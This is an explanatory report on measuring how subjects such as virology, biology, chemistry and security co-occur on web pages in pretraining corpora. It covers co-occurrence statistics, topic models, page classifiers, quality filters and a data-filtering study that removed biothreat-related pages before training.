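# How knowledge domains co-occur in web pretraining text, and what that predicts about separate units in a network

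## What does it mean for two subjects to vary independently in web text?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. In the first stage of its training, called pretraining, it reads an enormous collection of text, the corpus, and learns to predict how each piece continues. Most of that text comes from the public web. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading models as relying overwhelmingly on web text, using trillions of words of it.

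Whether a web page covers one subject depends, to varying degrees, on what else it covers. A page that explains how influenza viruses enter a cell will nearly always contain some general biology, while a page of cake recipes almost never will. If virology hardly ever appears without biology, a network might store both in the same place. This could make it harder for developers to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses without damaging its knowledge of biology.

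### From web pages to units

The usual raw material for web pretraining text is Common Crawl, a public archive that has taken regular snapshots of the web since 2007. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how they turned 96 of these snapshots into a corpus. They extracted the readable text from each page and removed adult sites, pages in languages other than English and badly repetitive text, which left about 36 trillion tokens (the pieces of text, typically words or parts of words, that a model reads and predicts one at a time). Removing near-copies of pages within each snapshot reduced this to 20 trillion, and further filters reduced it to 15 trillion.

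The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. It computes these probabilities with a long series of multiplications and additions, and the numbers it multiplies by are its weights. After each batch of training text, a procedure works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have made the actual next tokens more probable, and shifts the weight in that direction. The small models that Penedo and colleagues trained to compare versions of their data read about 2 million tokens for each adjustment, or roughly a thousand sequences of 2,048 tokens.

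The network holds its intermediate results in hidden layers between the incoming token and the outgoing prediction. A hidden layer is a list of numbers that the network recomputes at every token, and each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Here, a unit counts as dedicated if it responds to one subject and removing it harms the model's predictions on that subject much more than on others. The second condition matters because a unit can be active on virology pages without contributing to the model's predictions there.

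The training procedure gives some reason to suspect that co-occurring subjects share units. When a unit is active on a page, it contributes to the network's predictions for that page, and training adjusts its weights to improve them. A unit that stays active throughout a page mixing cell biology and virology is adjusted for both subjects, and after thousands of such pages its weights may serve both. But training also adjusts the weights on biology pages that contain no virology, and those adjustments may favour separate units for the two subjects.

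### An invented corpus of one million pages

Measuring dependence exactly requires counts. Suppose we label each page for whether it contains biology and whether it contains virology. Biology here means general material about cells, genes and organisms, and labelers must apply the two labels separately. If virology counted as biology by definition, every virology page would be a biology page and there would be nothing to measure.

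The numbers in this table are invented for illustration.

| | Contains biology | No biology | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains virology | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| No virology | 19,050 | 979,950 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Two subjects are statistically independent when the presence of one does not change the probability of the other. The probability of finding both on a page then equals the product of their separate probabilities. Biology is on 2% of these pages and virology on 0.1%, so if they were independent, both would appear on 0.002% of the pages, or 20 pages. The table lists 950 such pages, 47.5 times as many.

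The simplest way to describe this dependence is with two conditional probabilities. Of the 1,000 virology pages, 950 (95%) contain biology. Of the 20,000 biology pages, the same 950 (4.75%) contain virology. This asymmetry is what one would expect between a broad subject and a narrow one inside it.

### Why a phi of 0.21 is not weak

A correlation coefficient puts the association into a single number, from −1 through 0 to 1. For two yes/no variables, coded as 1 and 0, the ordinary correlation coefficient goes by the name of phi. (For such variables a correlation of zero and statistical independence are the same thing. For variables with more than two values they are not, and two quantities can have zero correlation while still depending on each other.) The coefficient has uses far from language: *Statistical methods for constructing disease comorbidity networks from longitudinal inpatient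 data* applies a version of it to hospital records, to find which diagnoses tend to follow one another. With N pages in total, b of them containing biology, v containing virology and j containing both, the formula is

φ = (N·j − b·v) / √(b·v·(N − b)·(N − v))

In the invented counts, 95% of the virology pages contain biology. The correlation is still only 930,000,000 divided by about 4,425,000,000, or 0.21, which many readers would call weak.

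*Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* shows where the discrepancy comes from by splitting phi into two factors. The first is a difference between conditional probabilities. Here, biology is on 95% of virology pages and 1.9% of all other pages, a difference of 0.931. The second factor depends only on how common each subject is, and here it is 0.226. Their product, phi, is 0.21. The association is close to the strongest possible, but phi is low because biology is twenty times as common as virology.

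Phi can reach 1 only if the two subjects occur on exactly the same pages, which is impossible here because biology has 20,000 pages and virology has 1,000. With those totals, the maximum phi is 0.22, which would require every virology page to also contain biology. Phi in the invented corpus is about 95% of that maximum. Reports of phi for a broad subject and a narrow one should also give the maximum.

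Other coefficients have the same problem. The Jaccard coefficient, the number of pages with both subjects divided by the number with at least one, is only 0.047 here. *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients* found that phi and Jaccard correlated at 0.97 when both labels had a base rate of 0.1, and at 0.77 when one had a base rate of 0.1 and the other 0.5. Web subjects can differ in frequency by much more than a factor of five.

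### Normalised pointwise mutual information

Researchers who study text tend to prefer a measure that starts from the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence, the 47.5 above. The logarithm of this ratio is the pointwise mutual information. Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, used it to find associated words in newswire text, such as "doctors" and "nurses". It has no fixed upper limit, and so one cannot easily compare the score of a rare pair with that of a common one. Normalised pointwise mutual information, or NPMI, divides it by the largest value it could take for a pair that occurs together that often:

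NPMI = log( p(B,V) / (p(B)·p(V)) ) / log( 1 / p(B,V) )

where p(B), p(V) and p(B,V) are the shares of pages with biology, with virology and with both. Wettig and colleagues use this formula for a different pairing, the topic of a web page against its format (a tutorial, say, or a news article), and give its reference points: 0 suggests independence and 1 means complete co-occurrence. For two labels that almost never share a page it moves towards −1.

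The logarithm of 47.5 is 3.86 and the logarithm of 1/0.00095 is 6.96, so NPMI in the invented corpus is 3.86/6.96, or 0.55. This is higher than the phi of 0.21, but NPMI also has a ceiling, since full nesting with the same totals would give 0.57.

NPMI and phi are also both symmetric, a limitation that matters more when one subject is broad and the other narrow. Swapping biology and virology in either formula gives the same result, so neither shows which subject lies inside the other. Determining that requires the two conditional probabilities.

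These ratios can be unreliable for rare subjects. Church and Hanks found their ratio unstable at very small counts and ignored word pairs seen together five times or fewer. According to the work on hospital records, very rare diseases can produce unduly large ratios of observed to expected cases. The 950 shared pages in the invented example are enough to avoid this problem, but its 50 exceptions are a less reliable count.

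### Nesting, and the fifty pages outside the nest

One subject is nested in another when it appears only where the broader one does. Sanderson and Croft, in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, defined this with two conditions so they could build menus of terms automatically from document collections. A term x subsumes a term y if every document with y also has x, while some documents with x lack y. Many sensible pairs failed this test because a few documents had y without x, so they lowered the first requirement from 100% to 80%, a figure they chose by informal inspection. In the invented corpus, biology subsumes virology under the relaxed rule, since 95% of virology pages also have biology, but not under the strict rule, because the other 50 virology pages lack it.

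A page labelled virology but not biology might be a list of vaccination requirements for travellers, or a news item that counts cases in an outbreak without describing the organism. The label could also be wrong. A labeller that missed biology on one in twenty of 1,000 virology pages would produce 50 such pages, even if all 1,000 were also about biology. A single article copied by fifty websites would have the same effect, unless the people who built the corpus had removed duplicates.

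For most purposes one could ignore those 50 pages, but they determine whether the two subjects are range independent, a property much weaker than independence. Two variables are range independent when every combination of their extreme values occurs at least once. For yes/no variables, that means all four cells of the table contain at least one page. The term comes from *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's theory, which covers a simple class of networks, whether variables separate into different units depends on which extreme combinations occur rather than on how strongly the variables correlate. Biology and virology in the invented corpus are far from independent, but they are range independent because the 50 pages fill the cell that would otherwise be empty.

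The next table shows the invented corpus changed in two ways, along with a corpus in which the two subjects vary independently. In the full-nesting row, the 50 exceptional pages gain biology while the totals for both subjects stay the same. In the filtering row, a developer removes 900,000 of the pages that contain neither subject.

| Invented corpus | Virology pages with biology | Biology pages with virology | Phi | NPMI | All four combinations occur? |
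|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent subjects | 2% | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | yes |
| Original | 95% | 4.75% | 0.21 | 0.55 | yes |
| Full nesting | 100% | 5% | 0.22 | 0.57 | no |
| Original after filtering | 95% | 4.75% | 0.19 | 0.33 | yes |

Going from the original corpus to full nesting barely changes phi or NPMI, although range independence disappears. Filtering leaves both conditional probabilities and the four combinations unchanged but cuts NPMI from 0.55 to 0.33, because both subjects are now more common and their co-occurrence is less surprising. Corpus builders filter heavily. Penedo and colleagues, for example, also made a version of their data that keeps only 1.3 trillion tokens of educational text. An NPMI from one corpus therefore can't be applied to another without checking the totals.

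Range independence is sensitive to sample size. A random draw of 10,000 pages from the invented corpus would contain an average of ten virology pages, and an average of 0.5 of those would contain no biology. About six in ten such samples would have no virology page without biology, and an analyst with one of them would wrongly conclude that virology never appears without biology. Failing to find a combination in a sample is therefore poor evidence that it never occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens.

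### The stretch of text that one counts

So far we have counted by page, but we could instead ask whether two subjects appear on the same website, in the same passage of a few sentences, or at the same token.

Whole websites are the coarsest unit for counting co-occurrence. A university's site contains pages on biology, virology, law and parking, so at that level nearly every subject co-occurs with nearly every other. Sites also differ greatly in size. In a sample of 200 billion tokens, Wettig and colleagues counted about 18,500 web addresses with more than 1,000 documents each, and 14.7 million with fewer. Counting by site would give a large university's site the same weight as a hobbyist's three pages.

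Counting by passage or token can reverse the result of counting by page. Suppose that each of the 950 shared pages in the invented corpus has ten passages. In one version, nine passages are about general biology and the tenth is about viruses, with no overlap. In another, all ten passages mix the two subjects. The table of pages is the same for both versions, but counted by passage, the subjects never co-occur on these pages in the first version and co-occur in every passage in the second. At the token level, subjects co-occur when a single word counts for both, as "protein" might well do, while "capsid" (the shell of a virus) belongs more plainly to virology.

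Church and Hanks faced the same issue with words. They counted how often one word followed another within a window of a set length, and noted that short windows pick up fixed expressions such as "bread and butter", while longer ones show relations of meaning. They chose a five-word window as a compromise and added that the ideal length varies from case to case.

It is not obvious which level matters for a network. A unit takes a new value at every token, which is a reason to count co-occurrence over short stretches of text. But that value also depends on earlier tokens in the sequence, so nine passages of cell biology can influence how a unit responds when the tenth is about viruses. A co-occurrence figure is nearly meaningless without the length of text it was counted over, and a figure for whole pages does not establish how subjects co-occur at finer levels.

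### Co-occurrence in text and sharing in a network

Phi, NPMI and both conditional probabilities describe the corpus, and one can compute them before training a network. Finding out whether biology and virology share units in a particular trained network requires recording what its units do and what happens when one removes them.

Whether two subjects vary independently in the text does not determine whether a network gives them separate units. Subjects that nearly always appear together may still get separate units, because the network can learn the difference from other pages, such as the 19,050 pages in the invented corpus that contain biology alone. Perfectly independent subjects may share units if the network has more things to store than units.

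Co-occurrence also makes it harder to measure what a unit in the network responds to. In the invented corpus, a unit that responds only to general biology would be active on 95% of virology pages and 1.9% of other pages. An experimenter who compared only these two groups would find the unit about fifty times as likely to be active on virology pages, and might well record it as a virology unit. Comparing biology pages with and without virology would show the mistake, because the unit would be equally active on both.

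A unit that responds to either subject is a harder case, because it behaves exactly like the pure biology unit on all but 50 of the million pages. Dorrell and colleagues handle such leakage between variables by measuring how much a unit's activity reveals about one variable once the values of all the others are known. When biology is held absent, those 50 pages are the only positive examples of virology.

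## How do topic models and page classifiers measure which subjects occur together?

Unlike the invented corpus above, which had two labels on every page, real pretraining text is unlabeled, and nobody can label billions of pages by hand. Developers can instead use a topic model, which infers subjects from the words that documents have in common, or a page classifier, which assigns each page to a subject from a list that people drew up beforehand. Either method can estimate how much of a corpus concerns science or sport, but the two differ greatly in what information they keep about subjects that share a page.

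### Documents as mixtures of topics

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan published in 2003. A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. A topic that an analyst would call virology gives high probability to "virus" and "infection" and very low probability to "mortgage". Each document mixes all the topics in its own proportions, for example 70% general biology, 25% virology and 5% everything else.

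LDA describes a random process that could have produced a document. The process first draws the document's topic proportions. Then, for each word, it randomly picks a topic according to those proportions and a word according to that topic's probabilities. Given only the words, a fitting algorithm searches for the topics and proportions that make the observed documents most probable. Words that often appear in the same documents end up with high probability in the same topic.

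LDA gives every document a proportion for every topic, so a page can be partly biology and partly virology, as a study of co-occurrence requires. But it ignores word order, so nine passages on cells followed by one on viruses give the same result as ten mixed passages containing the same words.

Topic models can also obscure co-occurrence between subjects, because they use co-occurring words to find the topics. If the vocabularies of two subjects nearly always appear together, the best fit may be a single topic that contains both "cell" and "virus". Comparing topics then won't show that the two subjects occur together.

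### Why the Dirichlet makes topics nearly independent

LDA draws each document's topic proportions from a Dirichlet distribution because this makes the model easier to fit. The main drawback is that the distribution treats topics as nearly independent, which Blei and Lafferty (2007) explain in *A Correlated Topic Model of Science* by describing how to simulate it. The simulation draws a positive number for each topic from a Gamma distribution, independently of the other topics, then divides each number by the total so that the results sum to one. Before the division, the amount of biology in a document has no bearing on the amount of virology, and the division introduces only a slight negative correlation.

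The negative correlation arises because the topic proportions on a page sum to one. If biology takes up more of a page, everything else together must take up less. In any model of proportions, the covariances between biology's proportion and those of all other topics must sum to minus the variance of biology's proportion, so at least one of them is negative. If there are K interchangeable topics, the correlation between any two is −1/(K − 1), which is −0.5 for three topics and about −0.01 for a hundred.

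For a Dirichlet with unequal topics, the correlation depends only on the average proportions m₁ and m₂ of the two topics:

correlation = −√( m₁·m₂ / ((1 − m₁)·(1 − m₂)) )

Suppose biology makes up 2% of the words in an average document and virology 0.1%. Under the Dirichlet, the correlation between their shares is then −0.0045, regardless of how often the two subjects occur together. No choice of settings can make this correlation positive, so the Dirichlet cannot represent that pages on viruses tend to be about biology too.

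An analyst can still find positive correlations after fitting LDA by correlating the fitted topic proportions across documents. The Dirichlet is a prior on those proportions, and in a long document the words largely override it. The prior has more influence in short documents, and it also affects which topics the algorithm finds. A near-zero correlation from LDA is therefore weak evidence that two topics are independent.

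### A topic model with a covariance matrix

Blei and Lafferty's correlated topic model replaces LDA's Dirichlet with a logistic normal distribution. The model first draws a score for each topic, rather than a proportion, from a multivariate normal distribution. The scores can be any number. This distribution has a mean for each topic and a covariance matrix, whose entry for each pair of topics describes how their scores vary together. To turn the scores into proportions, the model raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. For example, scores of 2 for biology, 1 for virology and 0 for law become 67%, 24% and 9%. The rest of the process is the same as in LDA.

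Statisticians first developed the logistic normal for proportions, such as those of the minerals in a rock sample. Proportions must sum to one, which creates misleading correlations. If a page has 50 words of biology and 50 of virology, and its author adds 100 words on patent law, the proportions of biology and virology both fall from 50% to 25%, although the page contains as much of each as before. The ratio of biology to virology stays the same, and so does the difference between their scores, which is the logarithm of that ratio.

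Blei and Lafferty note that adding the same constant to every score in a document leaves its topic proportions unchanged. So if the constant varied from document to document, every entry in the covariance matrix would rise by the same amount with no change in the text. A positive entry for biology and virology therefore means little unless it is compared with the other entries.

The matrix also cannot show whether subjects are range independent, meaning that every extreme combination occurs at least once. The conversion from scores to proportions never yields exactly zero, so the model assigns every document at least a little of every topic. A normal distribution also gives some probability to every combination of scores, unless one score is an exact function of the others. A fitted model would therefore give some probability to pages with much virology and hardly any biology, even if the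 corpus had no such pages.

The extra flexibility also makes the model harder to fit. The exact calculation is intractable, so Blei and Lafferty approximated the distribution of each document's topic proportions with a simpler one. This approximation is fast but can be biased, and the search may stop at a local optimum rather than the best overall solution.

### The topic graph and the results on *Science*

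A covariance matrix for 100 topics covers 4,950 pairs, many of them associated only indirectly. Chemistry and virology might have positively related scores only because both tend to appear with biology. The inverse of the covariance matrix separates direct from indirect association. If the scores are jointly normal, a zero in the inverse means that two topics' scores are independent given all the other scores. The topic graph joins two topics if their entry in the inverse is not zero, so here it would join biology to chemistry and to virology, but not chemistry to virology.

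Entries estimated from real documents are almost never exactly zero. Blei and Lafferty therefore predicted each topic's score from the scores of all the others, using a regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero. They drew a line between two topics only if each had a non-zero coefficient in the regression for the other. A stronger penalty gives fewer lines, so a missing line can mean either a weak association or none. A line can also connect two topics that tend not to occur together, because negative coefficients count too.

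The researchers fitted 100 topics to 16,351 articles that the journal *Science* published from 1990 to 1999, after reducing the vocabulary to about 19,000 terms. The resulting graph shows recognisable groups, including one of genetics topics and another on the brain. The model also found mixtures of subjects within single articles. Given an article on how the Earth's iron core may affect its magnetic field, it retrieved others that likewise combined geology and physics. The researchers removed very rare topics from the published graph, along with topics that had no real subject, such as one that had picked up the journal's front matter.

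Blei and Lafferty tested whether the correlations improve the model on 1,452 articles from 1960. They fitted LDA and the correlated model to nine-tenths of the articles and calculated how probable each made the remaining tenth, repeating this until every tenth had served as the test. The correlated model fitted better at every number of topics they tried. LDA did best with around 30 topics and the correlated model with close to 90. This is plausibly because narrow topics tend to be related, which LDA's Dirichlet distribution cannot represent, so adding them helps LDA less. If so, an analyst who chooses the number of topics by LDA's fit may get broad topics in which related subjects have already merged.

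In a second test, both models predicted the rest of an article from some of its words. They were scored on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a prediction is spread over, so lower is better. With 50 topics and only a few words given, the correlated model's perplexity was nearly 200 words, or roughly 10%, lower than LDA's. After a few words on genetics, the correlated model could raise the probability of words on disease, whereas LDA needs words from each of the article's topics first.

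These gains are good evidence that topics in *Science* depend on one another, because they were measured on articles held out of training. They do not show how strongly any particular pair of topics is related. The test articles also came from a single edited journal, which is a poor sample of the web.

### Topic models on web text

In *Know thy corpus!*, Sharoff (2020) fitted LDA with 100 topics to each of three corpora used for pretraining. These were Wikipedia, ukWac (a crawl of British websites) and OpenWebText (about 8.7 billion words from pages that Reddit users had upvoted at least three times). Finding the topics of every OpenWebText document took 18 hours on one 24-core computer, so corpus size is not a serious obstacle to this kind of analysis.

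Sharoff summed the topic proportions over all documents in each corpus to measure how much of the corpus each topic accounts for. The sums don't show which topics shared a document. But they are computed from each document's topic proportions, and one could correlate those with little extra computation, subject to the limitations of the Dirichlet.

The topics are often a poor match for the subjects of interest. One of the ten largest topics in ukWac has the leading words "register", "mail", "fee" and "address", which describe a kind of form more than a field of knowledge. With 100 topics, the average topic covers 1% of the corpus, so a subject as rare as virology in the invented corpus, which appears on one page in a thousand, is unlikely to get its own topic.

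### One label per page

A page classifier avoids the problem of unnamed topics because people choose its labels. Wettig and colleagues built WebOrganizer, the best-documented classifier for pretraining text. After reviewing existing web directories, they defined 24 topics, such as Health and Religion, and a separate set of 24 formats, such as news article and tutorial. They refined the definitions by checking how a large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, sorted sample pages.

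Running such a model over a whole corpus would take too much compute, so Wettig and colleagues used distillation, training small classifiers with 140 million parameters to imitate it. They trained the classifiers first on a million pages labelled by a model that takes less compute to run, then on 80,000 labelled by the 405-billion-parameter model. They then applied the classifiers to a cleaned sample of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl.

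The classifiers are fairly accurate on clear cases. On pages where the large model gave a single topic a probability of at least 75%, the small classifier chose the same topic 93.5% of the time. Those pages were 86% of the test set. The remaining 14% probably include many of the pages that cover several subjects, which matter most for measuring co-occurrence.

To see whether topic and format are related, the researchers calculated normalised mutual information, or NMI:

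NMI = 2·I(T;F) / (H(T) + H(F))

H(T) is the uncertainty about a page's topic when nothing else about the page is known, H(F) is the same for its format, and I(T;F) is how much learning one reduces uncertainty about the other. An NMI of 0 means the labels are independent, and 1 means each determines the other. The NMI for topic and format was about 0.10, and the researchers concluded that treating them as independent is a reasonable approximation.

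NMI can be low even when rare labels depend strongly on each other, because it is an average in which common kinds of page count the most. In the invented corpus, 95% of virology pages contain biology, yet the NMI between the two subjects is only 0.07. The 979,950 pages with neither subject make up nearly all of the corpus, and knowing that a page lacks virology barely helps predict whether it contains biology. Wettig and colleagues did find some strongly related pairs, such as software development and documentation, by looking at individual scores (normalised pointwise mutual information).

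WebOrganizer's comparison of topic with format doesn't directly show which subjects occur together, and its topic labels can't show this either. WebOrganizer instructs the large model to choose the topic that best matches the page, or the most prominent one if there are several. A page that is 60% biology and 40% health therefore gets only one label. Since no page can have two topic labels, any two topics would appear to exclude each other completely, whatever the pages contained.

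The classifier calculates a probability for each of the 24 topics before choosing one, but these probabilities don't reliably show whether a page mixes topics. A probability of 50% for Health and 50% for Science & Technology could mean that the page covers both, or that it covers one subject that fits either label. Medicine falls under Health and biotechnology under Science & Technology, so a page only about vaccine design could be hard to place.

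The labels are also too broad. Science & Technology includes physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics and engineering, so a page that mixes chemistry and biology gets the same label as a page of pure chemistry or one on statistics. Even with several labels per page, these categories could not show how the sciences depend on one another. Wettig and colleagues list finer categories and multiple labels as future work.

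### Clustering page embeddings

Pages can also be grouped without a list of labels by using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. A common method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each page to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its pages, and repeats until little changes. Wettig and colleagues made 24 clusters from the same 200 billion tokens. The NMI was about 0.46 between cluster and topic and 0.13 between cluster and format, and both stayed within 0.03 of these values with 576 clusters. The clusters therefore mainly reflect what a page is about, though they match the topic labels only in part.

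Clustering has the same main defect as single labels, because it puts each page in exactly one cluster. The distance between two clusters doesn't measure co-occurrence. A cluster of pages on viruses may lie close to a cluster of pages on cells because the two use similar language, even if no page covers both subjects. A cluster may also consist of pages that all mix the same two subjects, but its name would probably mention only one of them.

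A more recent method shows how often a single label is not enough for a page. In *Unsupervised Topic Models are Data Mixers for Pre-training Language Models*, Peng, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) used SlimPajama, a corpus of about 590 million documents and 627 billion tokens. They grouped page embeddings into 10,000 clusters with k-means, rather than fitting a mixture of topics to each document as the title might suggest. GPT-4o, a language model, wrote a short summary of each cluster from a sample of its pages. The researchers then combined the clusters into 300 groups, each with a topic of up to three words, and GPT-4o merged these into 12 topics.

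To test the result, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o rank the most relevant topics for documents. The topic assigned by clustering was GPT-4o's first choice 57.23% of the time, among its first three 81.19% and among its first five 90.19%. They report all three figures because content typically spans several labels. The gap between 57% and 90% is consistent with many mixed pages, but it could also come from clustering errors. Five choices out of twelve would include a randomly picked topic 42% of the time, so the 90% figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks. Peng and colleagues also plan to use more than one topic per document.

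### A second label

Some recent datasets allow two subjects per page. Essential AI released *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a corpus of 23.6 billion Common Crawl documents with labels in twelve categories. A language model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained to imitate a larger one, produced the labels. The subject labels use a public-domain counterpart of the Dewey Decimal System, the numbering scheme found on library shelves, in which 5 stands for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra.

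Each document has a primary subject code and, where a second subject also fits, a secondary one. These subjects are narrower than WebOrganizer's. Counting how often each pair of codes appears on the same page would fill a table like the one for biology and virology, though two cautions apply.

First, the codes are nested, so every page with the code 512 also counts as a page on mathematics and on science. As with virology and biology, this overlap holds by definition, so it doesn't show which subjects tend to occur together. A useful count must therefore compare codes where neither contains the other, or count the secondary label separately.

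Second, two labels can't cover every subject on some pages. If a page covers biology, virology, chemistry and public health, at most one of its six pairs of subjects can be counted. Labeling one subject leaves less room for the others, much as a larger proportion for one topic in LDA leaves less for the rest, so a minor subject that shares a page with two major ones gets no label. Where the model's labels are correct, the counts would therefore be a lower limit on co-occurrence.

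The results also depend on how much of the page the classifier reads. Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Value*, extended the Essential AI categories and built a faster classifier on embeddings that cover only 512 tokens. Its agreement with the slower model fell only slightly for properties that usually show in the opening paragraphs, but fell by 17.4% for the detailed type of document, which depends on the full text. A classifier of this kind would miss a subject that first appears halfway down a long page.

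### Quality filters and the mix of subjects

These measurements all describe a particular corpus, but developers alter the corpus before training. A quality filter scores each page and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Unlike filters that target a single subject, it doesn't score subjects directly, but pages on some subjects score much higher than others. The table shows the percentage of tokens in five of WebOrganizer's topics before and after Wettig and colleagues used each of two filters to cut their 200 billion tokens to about 29 billion.

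| Topic | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter, which Penedo and colleagues built to select educational text, nearly quadruples the share of Science & Technology and cuts the share of Entertainment by four-fifths. The DCLM-fasttext filter selects pages that resemble a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4. It doubles the share of Science & Technology and slightly raises the share of Entertainment.

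To find out how much of a filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats, Wettig and colleagues trained small models on randomly chosen pages in the same proportions as the filtered data. Models matching FineWeb-Edu's proportions achieved 84% of that filter's average improvement on nine tests. Models matching DCLM-fasttext's achieved only 35%, so the benefit of DCLM-fasttext depends more on which pages it picks within each category.

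The way people collect pages has a similar effect. Sharoff compared three corpora from the web and found that OpenWebText has several large topics on American politics, ukWac has large ones on education, and Wikipedia has one on species of plants and animals. Sharoff attributes part of the difference to British government and university sites being easy to crawl, since they are less likely to block automated visitors. No one has a neutral sample of the web for measuring how subjects depend on each other.

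Filters also affect which pages remain within a subject. Varshney and colleagues labelled pages by how quickly their information goes out of date. News and editorials made up 88.9% of the most time-sensitive pages, while reference and educational documents made up 84.3% of those that never go out of date. Training only on pages that stay current improved results in reasoning and programming, which gives developers a reason to filter this way.

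Filtering could remove most of the virology pages that contain no biology, which are the pages that keep virology from being nested within biology. In the invented corpus, these 50 pages might be vaccination lists and news reports of case numbers. Suppose a filter keeps 10% of them and 60% of the 950 pages that contain both subjects. That leaves 5 virology pages without biology and 570 with it, so the share with biology rises from 95% to over 99%. The two subjects would still be range independent, but only because of those 5 pages.

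## How often do virology, biology, chemistry and security share a web page?

A literature search found no published table of how often virology, biology, chemistry and computer security appear together on the pages of an open corpus. One may still exist, especially among studies that search whole corpora for particular words. The closest figures come from an experiment in which researchers removed pages about dangerous biology from a corpus and trained language models on the rest. The experiment covers only the overlap between virology and biology, but it drew on more than 400 million web pages.

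### Why existing labels do not give the answer

Wettig and colleagues give each page a single topic, so their labels cannot show two subjects on one page. *Essential-Web v1.0* allows a second subject code, and counting pages by code takes only a short database query. Essential AI ran such a query for the mathematics code and found 116 million pages, just under 0.5% of the corpus.

These codes suit biology and chemistry better than virology and security. They have at most three digits, and the Dewey system, which they imitate, gives viruses (579.2) and computer security (005.8) their own numbers only after the decimal point. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) groups the codes into research fields that are also too broad to separate out virology or security. Chemistry is 540–549, medicine 610–619 and computer science 000–009, so security counts as computer science, and a page on a viral illness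 would probably count as medicine.

More labels per page would help only if the labels were narrow. In *ToReMi* (2025), a language model gives each text one to three topics, but the prompt for creating the topics specifies labels that are "as abstract as possible".

Another option is to search for words. *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024) retrieved the pretraining documents that mention two cultures, then used a topic model to find their topics. The same method would work with words from virology and chemistry, but it is less reliable when subjects share vocabulary. Pages on computer security often mention "viruses" and "infections", so a simple search would make security look closely related to virology.

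### How to count four subjects at once

A proper count needs four yes/no labels on each page, one for each subject. This gives 16 possible combinations, including none of the four. A classifier can produce these labels if it gives each subject its own probability, but not if it divides 100% among a list of topics. As in the invented corpus, a page labeled with one subject must not automatically be labeled with another.

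Distillation, the method behind WebOrganizer, could produce these labels, and people could check some of the large model's answers. Counting the labels gives a total for each of the four domains and a count for each of the six pairs. Dividing each pair's count by the total for each domain in the pair gives twelve conditional probabilities, such as the share of chemistry pages that contain biology.

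A random sample can easily miss rare pairs of domains, as the draw of 10,000 pages from the invented corpus showed. A more efficient design first divides the corpus with a quick word search. The analyst then labels many of the pages that match and fewer of those that don't, and weights each group's results by its share of the corpus.

Labelling errors can also make domains appear to co-occur. Suppose a classifier recognises every virology page in the invented corpus of the first section, but also mislabels as virology 2% of the 19,050 pages that contain biology alone. This adds 381 false virology pages. The measured share of biology pages that also contain virology rises from 4.75% to 6.7%, and more than a quarter of the pages labelled as virology contain none.

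### The filter in *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) combined a word search with a classifier in this way, but for one subject and to remove pages. The researchers, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, wanted to know whether a model trained without text on dangerous biology would remain ignorant of it.

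Their target, which they call biothreat proxy knowledge, is narrower than virology in some ways and broader in others. It is knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to what someone would need to cause harm with a pathogen. They defined it using WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2024. Its biology part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology, viral vectors and bioterrorism.

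WMDP also supplies labelled papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. One set contains 24,453 papers on the target topics, including those used to generate the benchmark's questions. The other contains 66,360 general biology papers. Li and colleagues left the target papers out of this second set and used keywords to exclude others on the same topics, so the two sets probably differ more than virology and biology papers normally do. Each paper also belongs to only one set, so the labels can't show how often the subjects mix.

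To build the word search, O'Brien and colleagues had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 of the target papers, choosing terms unlikely to appear in everyday text. The model then checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers. The final list has 6,178 terms, mostly specialised names and phrases from biomedical research. Many are also common in immunology, cell biology or routine laboratory work.

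Any page with two or more listed terms goes to a classifier that estimates the probability that a text is on target. The researchers trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, about a third of them on target. The classifier scores long pages in pieces, and the filter removes the whole page if any piece's score is above a chosen threshold.

### One page in nine

The term list matched 8.42% of the 409.9 million web pages in the pretraining corpus, or about 34.5 million pages. At a threshold of 0.5, where the classifier rates a page as more likely than not to be on target, the filter removed 0.94% of the corpus, or about 3.9 million pages. By this measure, roughly eight in nine pages that used the target vocabulary were about something else.

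The classifier's training data provide a second estimate. O'Brien and colleagues had a large language model label about 75,000 web pages that the term list had flagged, and it labeled 11.4% of them as on target, again about one in nine. The two estimates aren't independent, because the classifier was trained partly on these labels.

Ordinary biology accounts for many of the other pages. On a test set of WMDP papers and rewritten versions of them, the term list caught 98% of the target documents. It also caught slightly more than half of the non-target documents, and only 58% of the documents it caught were on target. Most of the non-target documents came from general biology papers, even though Li and colleagues had used keywords to keep the target topics out of those papers. Biomedical writing evidently uses much of the vocabulary of virology even when it isn't about viruses.

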